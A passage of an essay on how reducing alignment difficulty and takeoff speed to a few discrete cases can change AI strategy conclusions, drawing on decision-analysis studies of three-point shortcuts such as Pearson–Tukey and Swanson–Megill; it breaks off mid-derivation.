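# How reducing alignment difficulty and takeoff speed to a few cases changes AI strategy conclusions

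## What is lost when a continuous unknown becomes two or three cases

Alignment difficulty is how much work, time or skill it takes to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers intend. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of AI strategy depends on both, because alignment difficulty determines how much safety work is needed and takeoff speed limits the time available to do it. Both are unknown and could fall anywhere along a wide range, but people who argue about strategy tend to call alignment "easy" or "hard" and takeoff "slow" or "fast". The choice of those few cases can change which strategy looks best.

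Neither alignment difficulty nor takeoff speed has a natural unit. The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* grades difficulty from trivial to impossible and defines it as the "degree of complexity and effort required" to align an AI system with human values well enough to mitigate the risks. Years of safety work are a convenient but crude measure of that effort.

Takeoff has no agreed start or finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. He called decades to centuries slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast, which leaves no category for a takeoff of three weeks. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, starts at a narrower milestone, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and stops at an AI that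 dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, cites the group's estimate that this would take 1.5 years at full speed. Another paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), takes 18 months as its baseline, tries 36 months as a slow case, and finds that its results for competing labs keep the same direction. Testing those two values doesn't show whether the results would hold for a takeoff of three months.

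The strategic choice is whether to launch soon or take more time for safety work. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by how much time they make available: about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a single leading company uses its lead for safety work. Delay also has a drawback. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but stays there for more months, and the hazards add up over those months.

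Suppose the choice is between a "launch soon" strategy, which allows three years of safety work, and a "buy time" strategy, which allows ten. Three years is the top of Greenblatt's middle range.

### An example distribution

A probability distribution describes how likely an unknown quantity is to fall in any given range. Percentiles summarise the distribution. The quantity has a 10 per cent chance of falling below P10, a 50 per cent chance of falling below P50 (the median) and a 90 per cent chance of falling below P90. The expected value, or mean, is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability.

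Suppose the years of safety work needed follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The median (P50) is 2 years and the standard deviation is 1.5 in natural logarithms. P10 is then 0.29 years (about three and a half months) and P90 is 13.7 years. The mean is 6.16 years, more than three times the median, because a minority of very hard cases pulls it up. Some 77 per cent of the probability lies below the mean, and the hardest tenth of cases contributes 59 per cent of the mean. This is the example distribution, which is used to illustrate the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

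The distribution is lopsided because work can take far longer than planned but cannot take less than no time. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay from the Global Priorities Project, argues that when a problem's difficulty is uncertain even to an order of magnitude, beliefs about it should form a smooth, broad hump on a logarithmic scale. Its rough test for such ignorance is that no tenfold range should hold more than 30 per cent of the probability. The example distribution is too confident by that standard, since the range from 0.63 to 6.3 years holds about 56 per cent. The example also assumes that the problem has a solution, which *Ten Levels* does not take for granted. Real uncertainty about alignment may well be wider than in the example, and the losses described below correspondingly larger.

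### From an integral to a weighted sum

Discretization replaces a continuous distribution with a few values, each given a probability. Decision analysts usually use three values, though five is not uncommon, according to Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*. The motive is practical: a decision tree with many branches becomes too large to display, and every end point may need its own run of a resource-intensive model (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011, *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean*).

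AI strategists have a worse version of the same problem because they face many unknowns at once. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, describes one study with 14 unknowns and 47 possible values among them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Nobody can think through a strategy in each, but a person can reason about the nine scenarios that come from combining three timelines with three levels of alignment difficulty.

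The cost of the simplification is clearest in the comparison between two strategies. Let x be the years of safety work needed, f(x) its probability density, and Δ(x) the value of buying time minus the value of launching soon when the difficulty is x. The expected advantage of buying time is

A = ∫ Δ(x) f(x) dx

With n cases x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the integral becomes a weighted sum:

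Â = p₁Δ(x₁) + p₂Δ(x₂) + … + pₙΔ(xₙ)

Buying time is better if A, its true advantage, is positive. The approximation Â flips the ranking only if the error Â − A has the opposite sign to A and is larger in magnitude. An approximation can therefore be badly wrong about the value of each strategy and still pick the right one, provided it is wrong about both by a similar amount. When the strategies are close in value, however, a small error is enough to flip the ranking. Small errors matter for alignment because Δ(x) probably changes sign. *Ten Levels* argues that strategies that are beneficial, even necessary, when alignment is easy can be catastrophic when it is hard. The sum then combines gains at one end of the range with losses at the other, so the result depends on how much weight each end receives.

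The choice of cases may matter even when estimates of alignment difficulty are rough. Decision analysts have often assumed that their estimates are so rough that a little more error from discrete approximation hardly matters. Smith (1993), in *Moment Methods for Decision Analysis*, remarked on how little thought the field had given to the effect of these approximations on results. UT Austin's *New research provides guidance to practitioners for selecting a discrete approximation method* describes a test of the assumption, which found that the choice of method still mattered in many cases at the levels of assessment error seen in practice.

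### Three shapes of payoff difference

How much is lost by using a few cases depends on the shape of Δ(x). Suppose first that Δ(x) = x − 5, a straight line in which each extra year of difficulty adds one unit to the advantage of buying time and the delay itself subtracts five. Only the mean of x then matters, so a single case at the mean, 6.16 years, would give exactly the right answer, an advantage of 1.16 units. Three cases at P10, P50 and P90, with the weights of 25, 50 and 25 per cent common in the oil industry, have a mean of 4.49 years. The estimated advantage becomes −0.51 units, and the recommendation flips to launching soon. The error of 1.67 units is larger than the true advantage. Treating the median as the "central case" gives a still worse estimate of −3 units.

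If Δ(x) is curved, a correct mean is no longer enough. Bickel and colleagues give a minimal example: when x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of x² is 1, while the square of the expected value is 0. A second-order Taylor expansion shows where the gap comes from. With mean μ and variance σ²,

E[Δ(x)] ≈ Δ(μ) + ½ Δ″(μ) σ²

where Δ″(μ) measures how sharply the difference curves at the mean. A set of cases that keeps the mean but has a smaller variance s² produces an error of about ½ Δ″(μ)(s² − σ²). If the advantage of buying time accelerates with difficulty, the lost variance makes buying time look worse than it is; if the advantage levels off, the lost variance flatters it.

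Sensible-looking methods of reducing a distribution to a few cases usually lose variance. Replacing a uniform distribution with its three quartile points, weighted equally, halves the variance, as Bickel and colleagues note. A more careful method divides the distribution into intervals and represents each by its mean. This preserves the overall mean exactly, but Hammond and Bickel found that it can substantially understate the variance. Miller and Rice (1983) had already shown that such common methods systematically underestimate a distribution's moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on).

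Dividing the example distribution into its lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter gives three cases, with means of 0.37, 2.34 and 19.6 years. The three cases preserve the overall mean of 6.16 years but reduce the variance from 322 to 61. If the advantage of buying time were x² − 200, in arbitrary units, its expected value would be +160 under the full distribution and −101 under the three cases. The Taylor formula is exact for a quadratic like this one, but for other curves, with a distribution this skewed, the higher moments also matter and the formula is only a guide to the direction of the error.

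Choosing the points better can recover much of what is lost. Three points can match a distribution's mean, variance and next three moments, provided these are finite, which is enough to calculate the expected payoff exactly when the payoff is a polynomial of degree five or less. But the method is only reliable when such a polynomial approximates the payoff well, and in many arguments about alignment the payoff changes abruptly at a threshold.

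finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, describes problems on which effort pays off in a big way only once progress passes some threshold. If alignment is such a problem, a strategy succeeds when the difficulty is below the amount of work it allows and fails otherwise. Buying time then makes a difference only if the difficulty lies between three and ten years. Below three, both strategies succeed; above ten, both fail. What matters is the probability between the two limits, and neither the mean nor the variance reports it directly.

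The table gives the chance of success under the example distribution, with a one-year strategy added for comparison. The three cases are again 0.29, 2 and 13.7 years, weighted 25, 50 and 25 per cent.

| Safety work allowed | Chance of success, three cases | Chance of success, full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 32.2% |
| 3 years | 75% | 60.7% |
| 10 years | 75% | 85.8% |

No case falls between three and ten years, so the additional seven years add nothing on the three-case view, but they add 25 percentage points on the full distribution. If the delay does harm equivalent to 10 points, launching soon is better by 10 points on the three-case view, whereas buying time is better by 15 on the full distribution. Going from one year to three produces the opposite error, because the middle case falls in that gap and carries half the probability, so the gain appears to be 50 points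 when it is a little over 28. Moving the "hard" case from 13.7 years to 9.9 makes the seven extra years appear to add 25 points, which happens to be about right.

A single best guess is the extreme version of this mistake, because it implies that extra effort will either guarantee success or make no difference. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* replaces the guess with a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. Raising total effort from z₀ to z₁ within those bounds then adds ln(z₁/z₀) / ln(y/x) to the chance of success. Going from three years of effort to ten adds about 35 percentage points if the bounds are 1 and 30 years, but only about 17 if they are 0.1 and 100 years. The wider the uncertainty, the less likely any particular extension is to determine whether the problem is solved.

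The cliff is a simplification, as finm concedes, because partial solutions may have some value and nobody knows in advance how much effort the rest of the world will contribute. Greenblatt's plans also come with ranges of time. Uncertainty about a strategy's limits turns the cliff into a slope and makes the exact placement of the cases less decisive, but the cases still leave out the probability between three and ten years.

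### Recommendation, value and tail risk

Reducing a distribution to a few cases can change the recommendation, lose value, or hide tail risk, meaning the chance and severity of the worst few per cent of outcomes. These effects are worth checking separately because one can occur without the others. In the comparison of one year with three, at a delay penalty of 10 points, using the cases overstates the net gain as 40 points instead of 18. The better strategy still has the higher estimate, so someone who chooses it on that basis loses nothing.

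The value lost is the true expected value of the best strategy minus that of the strategy chosen using the cases. In the choice between three years and ten, it is 15 points. If the delay had reduced value by 24 points, using the cases would still have led to the wrong strategy, but the loss would have been only about one point.

Tail risk needs its own check because even a good approximation of the averages can miss it. Bickel and colleagues caution that cases which match many moments may still fail to match particular percentiles or extreme values, so they are a poor basis for estimating the probability of exceeding some level. With three cases, for example, the ten-year strategy falls short 25 per cent of the time, always by 3.7 years. With the full distribution, it falls short only 14 per cent of the time, but 5 per cent of the time it does so by more than 13 years.

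## Three-point shortcuts in oil and gas decisions

The 25–50–25 weights used above come from the oil and gas industry, where companies must value reserves they cannot see. A geologist can usually give low, middle and high estimates of the oil in a field, but rarely a whole probability curve. A three-point shortcut uses only those three percentiles and gives them fixed weights, whatever the shape of the distribution. Decision analysts have tested such shortcuts since the 1980s, and their results show which features of a distribution are preserved when it is reduced to three cases.

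### How the fixed rules arose

The statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey published the oldest of the rules in 1965. They estimated the mean by weighting P5, P50 and P95 by 0.185, 0.630 and 0.185, and gave a separate, more complicated formula for the standard deviation. In an internal Exxon memo in 1972, Roy Swanson estimated a field's mean reserves by weighting P10, P50 and P90 by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Hammond and Bickel recount that Megill, who first published Swanson's formula, stressed that it should not be applied to highly skewed lognormal distributions.

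The 25–50–25 rule came from the Stanford Research Institute, where by the early 1970s Jim Matheson and his colleagues had a method for fitting three cases to each distribution separately. On a bell curve, the method gives almost exactly P10, P50 and P90 with weights of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, so the institute's analysts adopted those numbers as a shortcut. Members of the group later founded a consultancy, Strategic Decisions Group, which trained hundreds of oil and gas professionals. Two of its consultants, McNamee and Celona, wrote in 1990 that the shortcut was only for the early stages of an analysis and told readers to fit the distribution "more carefully later on!" According to Bickel and colleagues, the industry has largely forgotten this advice, and some companies require either 25–50–25 or Swanson's weights in every project valuation.

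*Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables* (Keefer and Bodily, 1983) moved from estimating a mean to replacing a whole distribution. It proposed treating the Pearson–Tukey and Swanson formulas as complete distributions with three possible values each, so that analysts could put them in a decision tree. A formula that estimates the mean well may still be a poor substitute for the whole distribution, because infinitely many distributions share the same mean. Zaino and D'Errico later added two rules adapted from a method of experimental design.

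| Shortcut | Outer cases | Weight on each outer case | Weight on P50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50–25 (McNamee–Celona) | P10 and P90 | 25% | 50% |
| Swanson–Megill | P10 and P90 | 30% | 40% |
| Pearson–Tukey | P5 and P95 | 18.5% | 63% |
| Miller–Rice | P8.5 and P91.5 | 24.8% | 50.4% |
| Zaino–D'Errico, improved | P4.2 and P95.8 | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Zaino–D'Errico, equal weights | P11 and P89 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

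Oil companies often count percentiles from the top, so that their P90 is the low case. Here P90 is always the high one.

### Brackets and quadrature

An analyst who has the whole distribution can fit the cases to it. The example used a bracket method, which divided the distribution into its lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter and used the mean of each interval, or bracket, as the value of the case. Some analysts use the median instead.

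A bracket's median is easier to find than its mean. The median of the highest quarter is P87.5, whereas finding the mean requires either integration or judging by eye where a vertical line on a drawn cumulative curve cuts off equal areas on either side. On a bell curve, the bracket medians are P12.5, P50 and P87.5, while the bracket means are P10.2, P50 and P89.8, which is why the 25–50–25 rule uses P10 and P90. The two methods differ more when the distribution is skewed. With a long upper tail, the top bracket's median is well below its mean, so using bracket medians makes even the overall average wrong.

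Bracket means avoid that error but lose variance. Miller and Rice's proof, as Bickel and colleagues explain it, rests on Jensen's inequality: for a function that curves upwards, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. Squaring curves upwards, so within any bracket i

E[X² | i] ≥ (E[X | i])²

and the two sides are equal only if the bracket contains a single value. Weighting each bracket by its probability and adding up gives the true average of x² on the left and the average over the cases on the right. The overall mean is the same for both, so the variance of the cases must be too small. The shortfall is

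Var(X) − Var(cases) = Σ pᵢ Var(X | i)

which is the average variance inside the brackets. In other words, the cases lose exactly the differences between outcomes that the analyst has merged. For a bell curve with a variance of 1, three bracket means have a variance of 0.81. The same argument applies to every even power of x and, if x cannot be negative, to the odd powers above the first.

Gaussian quadrature, which dates back to Gauss in the nineteenth century, is how three points can match a distribution's first five moments. Three cases have three values and three probabilities. That makes six unknowns, enough to satisfy six equations:

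p₁x₁ᵏ + p₂x₂ᵏ + p₃x₃ᵏ = E[Xᵏ] for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The equation for k = 0 makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the three cases can be found by hand. Because the curve is symmetrical, they must lie at −a, 0 and a, with probabilities p, 1 − 2p and p, and the equations for odd k then hold automatically. The second moment is 1, so 2pa² = 1, and the fourth moment is 3, so 2pa⁴ = 3. Dividing the fourth-moment equation by the second-moment equation gives a² = 3, so p = 1/6. The outer cases lie 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, at P4.2 and P95.8. The improved Zaino–D'Errico rule applies this solution to every distribution, whether or not it is a bell curve.

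Skewed distributions need quite different cases. For an exponential distribution, which peaks at zero and has a long upper tail, quadrature gives P34, P89.9 and P99.8, with probabilities of about 71, 28 and 1 per cent. None of the fixed rules includes a case with a 1 per cent probability far out in the tail. Changing the weights on the usual P10, P50 and P90 may not help either, since Bickel and colleagues report that for even a modestly skewed lognormal, very often no weights on these percentiles match both the mean and the variance.

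Quadrature is also harder to use in practice, because the analyst has to know the distribution's moments and, outside the common families, needs software for the calculation. The shortcuts remain in use because they require only three numbers from an expert.

### Accuracy by shape

Keefer and Bodily tested the rules on 78 single-humped beta distributions, a flexible family with a lower and an upper limit. They assumed that the expert's percentiles were perfect, so any error came from the rule. On average, Pearson–Tukey missed the variance by 0.46 per cent and Swanson–Megill by 2.7 per cent, while five equally weighted bracket medians missed it by 21.5 per cent. They also tested sums and products of pairs of unknowns, using 216 joint distributions, and Pearson–Tukey's average variance errors stayed below 0.6 per cent for both. However, they warned that errors could build up when payoffs were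 strongly curved or the unknowns depended on each other.

These were favourable conditions. Hammond and Bickel tested a much wider range of distributions using the Pearson system, a set of distribution families covering every possible combination of skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (roughly, how heavy its tails are). They chose about 2,800 shapes from a grid of squared skewness up to 4 and kurtosis up to 10. For each shape, they applied every rule and compared the mean and variance of the resulting cases with the true values.

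For humped beta distributions, the average absolute error in the variance was 1.1 per cent for Pearson–Tukey, 1.2 per cent for the improved Zaino–D'Errico rule, 7.8 per cent for Swanson–Megill and 20.4 per cent for 25–50–25. The worst errors were about 10, 16, 20 and 32 per cent respectively. Errors in the mean were far smaller, averaging more than 1 per cent only for 25–50–25.

The poor result for 25–50–25 is unsurprising because the rule imitates bracket means, which lose variance. On a bell curve with a variance of 1, its cases have a variance of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for Swanson–Megill and 1.00 for Pearson–Tukey. Small changes in the percentiles make a large difference. The Miller–Rice rule has nearly the same weights as 25–50–25 but puts its outer cases at P8.5 and P91.5. *Online Supplement for Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2012)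 reports that Miller–Rice's average variance error on humped beta distributions was 9.6 per cent, less than half that of 25–50–25.

The next table gives Hammond and Bickel's average variance errors for five kinds of shape, with three bracket means for comparison. A minus sign means the cases understate the variance. Overstatements and understatements can cancel in these averages, which matters most in the last row.

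| Shape | Pearson–Tukey | Zaino–D'Errico (improved) | Swanson–Megill | 25–50–25 | Bracket means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humped, limits at both ends | −0.3% | 0.0% | −5.3% | −20.4% | −22.2% |
| J-shaped, limits at both ends | +10.0% | +12.0% | −6.7% | −19.7% | −24.8% |
| Limit at one end only | −4.5% | −2.1% | −16.6% | −29.8% | −27.1% |
| No limits | −6.8% | −4.7% | −17.3% | −30.9% | −26.2% |
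| U-shaped | +21.4% | +15.4% | +30.4% | +15.5% | −20.7% |

Pearson–Tukey and the improved Zaino–D'Errico rule do best on most shapes because their outer percentiles are further into the tails. Other studies have also found similar percentiles to work well. Johnson (1998), in *The robustness of mean and variance approximations in risk analysis*, found that a weighted average of the median and the two 4 per cent points (P4 and P96) estimated the mean consistently across beta, gamma, lognormal and F distributions. Hammond and Bickel searched for the best three-point rule for distributions with a limit at one end and also arrived at P4, P50 and P96, with weights almost identical to Zaino and D'Errico's.

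Years of safety work would be bounded at only one end, so the third row is the closest to the example distribution. Even that row is too optimistic, because a lognormal distribution falls outside Hammond and Bickel's grid once the standard deviation of its logarithm is a little above 0.5, and the example distribution has 1.5. They found that extending the grid by half in each direction did not change their conclusions, but the example distribution would still lie far outside it.

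### Beliefs with two humps

U-shaped distributions have most of their probability near the two ends. The belief that alignment is either trivial or nearly impossible has this shape, and no three-point shortcut suits it. Hammond and Bickel found that none of the shortcuts they tested, including the new ones they designed, worked well over even a quarter of the region of U-shaped distributions. In the worst cases, Swanson–Megill overstated the mean by 45 per cent and the variance by 80 per cent, and Pearson–Tukey understated the mean by 41 per cent.

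An extreme version of the belief shows why. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that alignment is trivial, scored as 0, and a 40 per cent chance that it is nearly impossible, scored as 1. P5, P10 and P50 are then all 0, while P90 and P95 are 1. Each rule therefore gives "nearly impossible" the fixed weight of its top case instead of the true 40 per cent. That weight is 18.5 per cent for Pearson–Tukey, 25 per cent for 25–50–25 and 30 per cent for Swanson–Megill.

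Small changes in belief can also have disproportionately large effects. If the chance that alignment is nearly impossible rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the median jumps from 0 to 1, and the Pearson–Tukey estimate rises from 18.5 to 81.5 per cent. A strategist using the rule could switch from launching soon to the longest available delay because of that two-point change. The improved Zaino–D'Errico estimate rises from 16.7 to 83.3 per cent. These two rules have the best records on humped distributions, but they jump the most here because they put the most weight on the median.

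For distributions like these, Hammond and Bickel recommend a method that accounts for the actual shape, such as bracket means. In the 60–40 example, bracket means produce cases of 0, 0.3 and 1 with weights of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, which give the correct overall chance of 40 per cent. But they also assign half the probability to a moderately difficult world that the person holding the belief has ruled out. Two cases, 0 with a weight of 60 per cent and 1 with a weight of 40 per cent, would describe the belief exactly.

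### Skewed reserves and the value of a prospect

Skewness causes oil companies the most trouble because they generally assume that field sizes are lognormal. Keefer and Bodily had already calculated how the shortcuts' errors grow as a lognormal distribution widens. When the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, Pearson–Tukey understates the variance by 6 per cent and Swanson–Megill by 20 per cent. These errors rise to 37 and 60 per cent at a standard deviation of 1.0, and to 77 and 90 per cent at 1.5, the spread of the example distribution. Errors in the mean are smaller, at 1.5 and 5.1 per cent for a standard deviation of 1.0.

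Bickel and colleagues examined the industry's defence of Swanson's weights. Pete Rose, a consultant who recommends the weights for reserves, argued that analysts should cut off the top 1 per cent of a lognormal because fields that large are much rarer than the curve implies. In Rose's example, truncation reduces the error in the mean to 1.5 per cent, but the weights still understate the variance by 59 per cent. For a slightly more skewed truncated lognormal, they understate the mean by 10 per cent and the variance by 77 per cent.

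A better remedy is to work with the logarithm of reserves, which follows a bell curve. The analyst applies the shortcut to the logarithms to get their mean m and variance s², then calculates mean reserves as exp(m + s²/2). Swanson's weights give nearly perfect results when used this way. The improvement comes entirely from the formula, though. Taking logarithms does not change which field is at P10 or P90, so someone who wants three scenarios to think through gets the same three fields as before after converting back into barrels.

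Bickel and colleagues show how the errors affect the valuation of a hypothetical prospect. Its reserves are lognormally distributed, with a mean of 90 million barrels of oil equivalent and a standard deviation of 118 million (1.0 for the log of reserves). They valued the prospect in three cases. In the linear case, each barrel is worth $5. In the concave case, extra barrels are worth progressively less, for instance because the host government takes a larger share of big fields. In the convex case, extra barrels are worth progressively more, as when a project has large fixed costs. They calculated the exact values from 100,000 random draws.

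| Method | Error in mean value, concave | Linear | Convex | Error in variance of value, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson–Tukey | 0% | −1% | −4% | −36% |
| Zaino–D'Errico (improved) | 0% | −1% | −3% | −30% |
| Swanson–Megill | −3% | −5% | −9% | −60% |
| 25–50–25 | −8% | −11% | −15% | −66% |
| Three bracket medians | −14% | −17% | −21% | −75% |
| Three bracket means | +2% | 0% | −4% | −54% |

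In the linear case the prospect is worth $450 million. The 25–50–25 rule values it at about $400 million, so a company using the rule would turn down an asking price of $425 million and forgo an expected gain of $25 million. At $300 million the error would do no harm, since the company would buy either way. The variance also matters when several companies bid for a prospect because, as Bickel and colleagues point out, a bidder who underestimates the uncertainty is more likely to overpay.

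Three well-chosen cases are a respectable way to calculate an average, even though computers are now fast enough to draw thousands of random values from the full distribution, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Simulation has sampling error. Bickel and colleagues calculated that, for a lognormal with a standard deviation of 1.0 in logs, simulation needs 560 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of estimating the mean more accurately than the 25–50–25 shortcut, 2,495 to do so for Swanson–Megill and 29,499 for Pearson–Tukey. Simulation also becomes awkward when there are later decisions to make. If a company will decide whether to drill after seeing a seismic survey, each of 1,000 simulated surveys may need 1,000 simulated wells, or a million runs in all.

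### Other measures of a good approximation

Averages are not always enough, because many decision-makers would accept a lower average in return for less risk. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person would accept in its place. For someone with exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, it is

CE = −R ln E[e^(−x/R)]

where R is the person's tolerance for risk. The exponential contains every power of x, so the certainty equivalent depends on all the moments of the distribution. Keefer (1994), in *Certainty Equivalents for Three-Point Discrete-Distribution Approximations*, tested six shortcuts on this measure, using 169 beta distributions and four lognormals. Pearson–Tukey had the smallest errors across several levels of risk aversion, and several other rules were also quite accurate, provided that neither the risk aversion nor the shape of the distribution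 was extreme.

Outside those limits, matching the moments does not guarantee accuracy. Keefer noted that some three-point approximations match the first several moments exactly and still give poor certainty equivalents. For example, take the three quadrature cases for a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. When R is 1, the true cost of the risk is 0.5 and the cases give 0.494. When R is one-third, the true cost is 1.5 but the cases give 1.14, because for someone this cautious most of the cost comes from outcomes worse than the lowest case. People mainly concerned with avoiding a catastrophe are in much the same position.

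The ranking of the methods changes again if the aim is to get probabilities right. Keefer and Bodily measured the largest gap between the true cumulative curve and the staircase formed by the cases. For a rule with fixed percentiles, this gap is the same for any shape of distribution: 0.315 for Pearson–Tukey and 0.2 for Swanson–Megill. The Pearson–Tukey gap occurs at the median, where the staircase jumps from 0.185 to 0.815 while the true value is 0.5. Five bracket medians, which did so badly on variance, have a gap of 0.1. Kennan (2006), in *A Note on Discrete Approximations of Continuous Distributions*, showed that equally weighted bracket medians fit the cumulative curve best for a given number of points.

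A strategist therefore has to know what the cases are for before choosing them. Keefer and Bodily pointed out that some decisions switch when an unknown passes a critical level, as the choice between three and ten years of safety work does. For such decisions, they advised analysts to draw a smooth curve first and then choose cases that represent the critical interval well, because a general-purpose rule may not.

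### Rough inputs

UT Austin describes a test of the objection that experts' estimates are too rough for the choice of discretization method to matter. Hammond and Bickel (2017) ran this test in *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error*. They took a range of beta distributions and treated each as an expert's assessment. They then allowed for errors in the expert's P10, P50 and P90, which gave a set of distributions that could be the true one. Finally, they compared how much the moments varied across that set with how much they varied between discretization methods.

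The objection was half right. According to a UT Austin study, the choice of method has little effect compared with assessment errors if only the mean matters. If the variance or a higher moment matters, the choice is important even when assessment errors are large. The finding about the mean may not carry over to alignment difficulty, because the study used only beta distributions and left lognormals to future work, and the methods differ noticeably even in the mean for skewed lognormals.

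An expert may guess too high or too low, but 25–50–25 consistently understates the variance of humped distributions. On a bell curve it loses 18 per cent of the variance, about as much as if an expert had placed both P10 and P90 a tenth too close to the median. If an overconfident expert makes that error and the analyst then applies 25–50–25, the result understates the variance by a third.

One argument for the industry's habits is that experts' inputs are rough. Hammond and Bickel cite two studies from 1980 which found that people assess P10 and P90 more accurately than P5 and P95, the percentiles that Pearson–Tukey requires. They therefore looked for the weights on P10, P50 and P90 that gave the smallest error in the mean. These were 0.296, 0.408 and 0.296 for humped distributions with two limits, and 0.308, 0.384 and 0.308 for distributions with one limit, both close to Swanson's 30–40–30.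 So an analyst who can only get P10 and P90 from the experts, and who only needs a mean, has good reason to prefer Swanson's weights to 25–50–25, at least if the distribution is not too skewed. But even the new weights understate the variance by 14.5 per cent on average for distributions with one limit.

### Cases fitted to one decision

Practice has been slow to change. Strategic Decisions Group's summary of Hammond and Bickel still describes 25–50–25 and 30–40–30 as typical weights on most decision analysis projects. Researchers, meanwhile, have moved away from universal rules. *Gaussian Quadrature for Non-Gaussian Distributions* (Barbiero and Hitaj) covers moment matching for distributions that are not bell curves. *Discretization approximation* (Xiong, 2025) offers a deterministic alternative to Monte Carlo for Bayesian computation. The analyst calculates the height of the probability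 curve at a set of points fixed in advance and treats those heights as probabilities. This method is for computing with a distribution and doesn't help a strategist choose which three futures to discuss.

Woodruff and Dimitrov (2018), in *Optimal discretization for decision analysis*, come closer to the strategist's problem because they fit the cases to the decision. They object that existing rules consider only the distribution, or a family of distributions. Given a specific decision model, their method finds the discretization that makes the estimated certainty equivalents as accurate as possible on average. The analyst still needs only a few assessments and does not have to know the form of each distribution. Woodruff (2020), in *Discretization in decision analysis*, added a measure of how closely the cases follow the shape of the cumulative curve and examined how errors in the assessments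 affect the choice of cases.

For alignment, this approach would place cases where the strategies differ, for example between three and ten years of safety work, even if no standard percentile falls there. But the analyst has to specify the payoffs first, and people who disagree about AI strategy often disagree about the payoffs too. Woodruff and Dimitrov also designed their method for repeated decisions. The effort of fitting a rule is easier to justify for an oil company that can use it on its next hundred wells than for a government that may decide only once how long to delay superintelligence.

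## Which approximations keep tail risk

Decision analysts have mostly judged three-point shortcuts by the mean and the variance, and neither reveals much about the worst outcomes. The worst-5% average, which people in finance call conditional value at risk, is a more direct measure. Let Q(u) be the value that the unknown quantity has a probability u of falling below. Then

worst-5% average = (1/0.05) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 0.95 to 1

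In the example distribution, the hardest 5% of cases need an average of 54.5 years of safety work, almost nine times the mean across all cases. A ten-year delay would leave those cases 44.5 years short on average.

### Eight approximations of the example distribution

The table shows eight approximations applied to the example distribution, again only as an illustration. Where the top case has a weight of 5 per cent or more, it makes up all of the worst 5 per cent, so the worst-5% average is the value of that case.

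| Approximation | Mean (years) | Chance of needing over 20 years | Worst-5% average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 6.16 | 6.2% | 54.5 |
| Median alone | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Two equal cases at the quartiles | 3.1 | 0% | 5.5 |
| 25–50–25 | 4.5 | 0% | 13.7 |
| Swanson–Megill | 5.0 | 0% | 13.7 |
| Pearson–Tukey | 5.7 | 18.5% | 23.6 |
| Zaino–D'Errico (improved) | 5.8 | 16.7% | 26.7 |
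| Bracket means, 25/50/25 | 6.16 | 0% | 19.6 |
| Bracket means, 50/45/5 | 6.16 | 5% | 54.5 |

Swanson–Megill gives a more accurate mean than 25–50–25 but the same worst-5% average, because both rules put their top case at P90. Changing the weights cannot improve that average while the top case stays at P90. Pearson–Tukey and Zaino–D'Errico put their top case further out and come within 10 per cent of the true mean, but they make the tail less than half as severe as it should be and about three times as likely as it should be.

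The bracket means, weighted 25/50/25, have the right mean but assign zero probability to needing more than 20 years. That zero depends partly on where the threshold falls, because with so few cases any such probability moves in large steps. Lowering the threshold to 19 years would raise the approximation's probability from 0 to 25 per cent, while the true probability would rise only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent.

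These errors can change a decision. Suppose a government could pay 1 unit now for a standing agreement to extend a pause past 20 years, and the agreement would return 1 unit for every year of work needed beyond 20. The expected return under the full distribution is 1.75 units, so the agreement is worth buying. Five of the eight approximations put the return at zero because they have no case above 20 years. Pearson–Tukey puts it at 0.66, still less than the cost. Only Zaino–D'Errico, at 1.12, and the last set of brackets, at 1.73, lead to the right choice.

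### A separate bracket for the worst cases

The last row of the table also has three cases, which are the means of the easiest half, the next 45 per cent and the hardest 5 per cent of the distribution.

The mean of the top bracket takes a few lines to derive. Write the years needed as X = exp(μ + σZ), where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, μ = ln 2 and σ = 1.5. The top 5 per cent begins at z = 1.645, so its mean is

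E[X | Z > 1.645] = (1/0.05) ∫ exp(μ + σz) φ(z) dz, with z running from 1.645 upwards

where φ is the height of the bell curve, proportional to exp(−z²/2). Completing the square gives

σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The factor exp(μ + σ²/2) comes out of the integral, and it is the overall mean of 6.16 years. What remains under the integral is a bell curve centred on σ instead of 0, and the area under it above 1.645 is Φ(σ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. So

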